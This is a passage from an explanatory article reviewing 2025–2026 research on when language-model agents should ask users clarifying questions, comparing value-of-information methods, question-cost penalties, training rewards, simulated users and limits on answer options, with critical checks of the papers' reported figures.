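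Picking the best of several draft questions adds another error. Suppose five questions are each worth 0.04 and each take effort equivalent to 0.05, so the agent should ask none of them. If its estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest estimate will average about 0.075, and the agent will ask a question nine times in ten.

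### A fixed charge for every question

Dong and colleagues tested their agent in four domains:

- guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, using real conversations between doctors and patients;
- predicting which of three flights a user will prefer, given five of her earlier choices;
- buying a product from a request that omits details such as size or colour.

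The agent earned 1 point for identifying the correct animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis. It ran on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, and asked only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In the main tests, each question reduced the score by 0.01 or 0.05 points, regardless of its length or number of options.

Two of the conversations show how the stakes affected the value-of-information agent. At 0.05 points per question, it stopped after eight questions about an animal and correctly guessed an alpaca, though it was only 55% confident. A rival that kept asking until it was 90% confident needed 17 questions to reach the same guess. In the medical case, the rival stopped after nine questions, 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent asked 13 questions and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

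Dong and colleagues compared the agent with four simpler policies: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model's confidence reaches a threshold, and letting the model decide. They tuned the number of questions and the confidence threshold for each setting. They report that their agent matched or beat the best of these policies in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points. But they also report a score of 14.14 against 11.49 for one setting, a gap of 2.65 points, which exceeds the stated maximum.

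The two figures come from different comparisons. The 11.49 belongs to the best agent with a confidence threshold, in the combined animal and medical game with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01. The best baseline of any kind in that setting had a fixed schedule of up to 20 questions and scored 14.40, so the value-of-information agent was in fact 0.26 points behind. The 1.36 comes from the same game with Gemini, measured against the best baseline of any kind:

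| Cost per question | Best baseline | Value-of-information agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues describe the 1.36 as a gain in "high-cost settings", but it occurs at the middle cost, and the agent lost at the two highest. At a cost of 0.20, it did worse than an agent that asked nothing. This should not happen on average if the agent's estimates are accurate, so it probably overestimated the value of its questions.

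The 1.36-point lead does not appear in the paper's more detailed results either. For the same model and game, the lead there is 0.26 points with a penalty of 0.05 and 1.42 points with a penalty of 0.01. The scores appear to be totals for ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20 points before penalties. A lead of 1.36 is therefore about 7% of the maximum.

Dong and colleagues do not list the 20 conditions. The detailed results cover 12 (two models, three tasks and two costs), and the agent falls slightly short of the best baseline in three of them. Adding the two clear losses in the table makes five shortfalls, so "matched" must include the small ones. The agent appears to do about as well as a policy tuned for each setting, without needing the tuning. This is useful because the best baseline varied between settings. With GPT-4.1, the best schedule in the combined game was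 20 questions at the lower cost and ten at the higher. The benefit is clearest in the flight task, where the agent earned a reward of 0.36 with 1.5 questions on average, while a fixed schedule needed four questions to earn as much.

### A charge for words

REVOIR lets the user set how many words she is willing to read and to write in each message. Messages within these limits are free, and longer ones cost

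(words read − reading limit) / reading limit + (words written − writing limit) / writing limit

where a negative term counts as zero. With limits of 100 and 50 words, an 80-word question costs nothing to read and a 125-word question costs 0.25, on a scale where a perfect final answer is worth 1. Unlike a fixed charge, this formula distinguishes between a reply of one word and a reply of two paragraphs. But it applies to each message separately, so a series of short questions is free. (A separate cap limits how many the agent can ask.)

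Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions with several interpretations each. One language model played a user with a particular interpretation in mind, and a judge model scored the final answer from 0 to 1 against a reference. They also built a variant called REIGN, which keeps the word charge but chooses questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the intent, not by how much they improve the answer. Comparing the two separates the effect of value from that of information gain. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model:

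| Word limits (read / write) | REVOIR: questions | REVOIR: score | REIGN: questions | REIGN: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| 200 / 100 | 4.0 | 0.544 | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.6 | 0.553 | 9.1 | 0.536 |

An agent that answered directly scored 0.495, and one that saw the correct answer and paraphrased it scored 0.619. On that scale, REVOIR's lead over REIGN in correctness is small. The difference in the number of questions is much larger when the word limits are generous, because REIGN keeps asking after its answers stop improving. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and an agent that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold were about as correct as REVOIR, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

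REVOIR's main practical drawback is the computation it needs. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ReAct, a common way of prompting a model to write out its reasoning and then choose what to do. With the small Llama model, ReAct scored 0.541 after 3.8 questions and used about 2,600 tokens (pieces of words) per conversation. REVOIR with the tightest limits scored 0.537 after only 1.9 questions, but used 10,600 tokens, about four times as many.

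The word limits are also harder to set than they appear. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each clarification from each method's correctness, and REVOIR scored highest for most penalty sizes. But for each size, they used the word limits that gave REVOIR its best result. A user who knows how much questions bother her would still have to find the limits that suit her.

### Acting first and accepting corrections

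Many methods assume that the conversation ends once the agent has acted. When users can correct a wrong answer instead, REVOIR counts acting as another way to learn:

value of acting = worth of the first attempt + P(correction) × (worth of the next attempt − cost of the correction)

It estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the probability of the likeliest intent.

Suppose two intents are equally likely, a right answer is worth 1 and a rejected one is worth nothing. If the agent asks first, the outcome is worth 1 − q, where q is the effort of answering the question. If it acts first, it is right half the time and otherwise needs a correction that takes effort r, so the outcome is worth 1 − r/2 on average. The agent should therefore ask only if a correction takes more than twice as much effort as a question, because every user has to answer the question but only half have to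 correct the agent. If the agent is 90% confident in one intent, a correction would have to take more than ten times as much effort. The calculation assumes that a wrong attempt does no harm in itself, which is reasonable for an answer in a chat but not for the purchase of a non-refundable ticket.

In the tests with Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR responded to the possibility of corrections as this reasoning suggests. With the most generous word limits, it asked 5.6 questions when corrections were impossible. When they were possible, it asked 2.6 and received 1.3 corrections, for a total of 3.9. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that the total rose for every other method. With the tightest limits, however, REVOIR's total also rose, from 1.9 to 2.2.

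REIGN, which uses information gain, had a slightly higher best score for correctness than REVOIR (0.577 compared with 0.569), but it took 6.9 questions and corrections in total, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR. A user would have to value the 0.008 improvement very highly to accept 3.3 more questions and corrections.

### Household tasks

The second test used ADAPT, a text simulation of a household with more than 230 objects. The agent has to do tasks such as making an omelette for a user with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. Its score is the share of those preferences it satisfies.

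REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions reached 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR reached 50% to 52%. It was also at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask along the way.

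These scores are weak evidence of how well agents weigh questions against effort. The penalty was 0.0005 per question instead of the word-based formula, so 20 questions lowered the score as much as a one-percentage-point drop in satisfied preferences. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues kept it that low because the methods they were comparing don't take the penalty into account. They also don't list REIGN among those methods, so the test doesn't compare choosing questions by value with choosing them by information gain.

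Part of REVOIR's advantage must come from how it uses the answers. With the examples, it beat an agent that always asked by about 6 points, and extra answers should never hurt an agent that uses them well. REVOIR did best when it kept a separate belief about each preference, which may have helped it remember and combine what the user had said.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Many language models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text they generate before they reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps a model detect ambiguous requests by running GPT-5.4-mini with the ReAct prompt at five levels of effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers did not steadily improve. They found similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the extra text goes into composing a better answer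 rather than considering whether to ask a question.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often covered several interpretations at once. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four versions of the film, while GPT-5.4-mini named only the actor from the 1947 version. With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini's direct answers outscored every method that asked questions. The judge model did not deduct points for length, but a user would have to read about as much in an answer that lists four versions as in a question with four options. The answer also spares the user a reply, so it may be the better choice when each version needs only a line. Participants in Tsvilodub and colleagues' bartender experiment took a similar approach, listing the drinks when there were few.

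### Training models to ask informative questions

REVOIR must simulate replies before every decision. Other methods from 2026 do most of this work in advance, by rewarding a model for informative questions during training or by selecting such questions as examples for it to imitate.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to advise a separate agent that uses software tools to handle retail and airline requests. After a tool call, the small model can ask the user a question. Its reward is the change, after the user replies, in the average log-probability it assigns to the tokens of the user's true goal, and it earns zero if it doesn't ask. Late in training, the average reward was at least 0.15, meaning that the goal's tokens had become at least 16% more probable on average.

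When Deng and colleagues paired the small model with five agents, it raised their average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking an average of 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%. For one agent, the success rate was 17.8% with the full reward but 12.8% when the reward counted only the probability after the reply, not the probability before it.

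That agent succeeded only 18.0% of the time even when it knew the user's full goal from the start, so most of its failures had causes other than missing information. The airline test also had only 50 tasks, so a gain of three percentage points there amounts to one or two tasks. In a further test, success rose with the maximum number of clarifications up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Deng and colleagues suggest that unnecessary exchanges distract the agent.

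*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, which adds two rewards to the one for a good final answer. The first measures how much the user's reply raises the log-probability that a copy of the model, kept fixed during training, assigns to the correct answer. The second is 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and −0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one.

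A test on questions about financial tables shows that the two rewards have different effects. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Training | Score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Without the information reward | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Without the bonus and penalty | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |

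The information reward mostly improves what the model asks, and the bonus and penalty teach it when to ask. In one typical success, the user requested an "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covers two years. A model that was only prompted asked for more context and received a rewording of the request, while CIGAsk asked which period the user meant.

CIGAsk still asks many unnecessary questions. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If 100 test requests had the same mix, the model would ask a question for about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would go to users who had already been clear. Li and colleagues count the time those users lose only through the penalty during training.

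The third method needs no correct answers or labels from people. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has five language models answer the same request, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If the answers differ in meaning, the request may be ambiguous. One differing answer is enough to exceed the entropy threshold, though a second judgement by a reasoning model can change the verdict. For an ambiguous request, the system drafts three questions, simulates a reply to each and has the five models answer again. It keeps the question that reduces the entropy most and uses it to train a single model, which can then decide by itself whether to ask a question and what to ask.

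When Yang and colleagues stopped selecting questions by information gain, the share of questions that addressed the right missing detail fell from 55% to 43% on one test set and from 72% to 51% on another. The decision whether to ask changed much less. Disagreement between models is an imperfect sign of ambiguity. Five models may disagree about a clear question because it is difficult, or agree on an unclear one because they all make the same assumption.

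CIGAsk and CLAIM measure information about the answer rather than about the user's intent, which brings them closer to the value of information. They give little reward to a question if the reply would leave the answer unchanged. But their information measures don't reflect how much a mistake matters, and none of the three rewards includes the time a user spends reading questions and replying.

### Simulated users

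Language models play the user in almost all of this research. These simulated users answer patiently, have settled preferences and read every word, so the effort of answering affects the results only through a number that the researchers choose. The simulator's behaviour can also change what a model learns. Deng and colleagues had to train with a strict simulator that revealed details only in response to specific questions, because with a more helpful one the model could have earned its reward by asking vague questions.

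Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did the most to check their simulated user. Nine people from their university read finished conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. Most of the disagreements were over the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, of which people would have rejected only 8. Real users might therefore correct an agent less often than simulated ones did, which would make acting first more attractive than the tests suggest.

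The same group also made the simulated user inattentive, so that one reply in five was something like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still gave the most correct answers when it could not be corrected. REVOIR and REIGN still performed well when the share of such replies rose as high as 90%, while the ReAct agents gave visibly worse answers. This is good evidence that REVOIR tolerates unhelpful replies. The test did not include confident mistakes, such as tapping the wrong line in a list, which could be more harmful.

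Experts and ordinary users compared CLAIM's responses with those of other models. They preferred CLAIM's more often than not against most of the models, though its advantage was smaller against the largest ones. These ratings don't measure users' effort, because the raters judged the responses without having to answer the questions to complete a task.

### How many options an agent may offer

Some agents limit the number of options by a fixed rule. Gemini CLI, an agent that people run from a command line, can ask one to four questions at a time, according to its official documentation, *Ask User Tool*. A multiple-choice question has two to four options, each with a label of one to five words and a brief explanation, and the agent can let the user select several. It can also ask for free text or a yes or no. It then waits until the user answers or dismisses the questions.

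Four questions with four options each allow 256 combinations of answers, or 8 bits, if the user picks one option per question. The four-option limit rules out a single list of eight bookings, but the agent could ask about the day and the seat separately in one message, which was the best choice in the earlier comparison of net values. The documentation gives no reason for the limits. Four options was also the best number for a voice assistant that needs 2 seconds per option, and reading an option with its explanation may take about as long.

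Neither value-based system includes a similar limit in its penalty for asking. Under the January agent's fixed penalty, the booking agent would always prefer the combined question to the date question, because the combined question is worth slightly more and carries the same penalty. REVOIR would not penalise the longer list either, since eight bookings of three words each come to 24 words, well below a limit of 100. Both agents are therefore biased towards long lists whenever they expect users to answer without mistakes.

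Dong and colleagues point out that their rule works with any cost function, so in principle a designer could simply replace the fixed penalty with one that also grows with each option. The right figures are hard to find, and none of these studies varied the number of options for real users. The closest recent evidence comes from Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, who timed people selecting from two to eight words, and Yeganloo and colleagues, who ran an experiment with lists of charities. The people in those two studies were not clarifying a request of their own to an agent that would then act on it.
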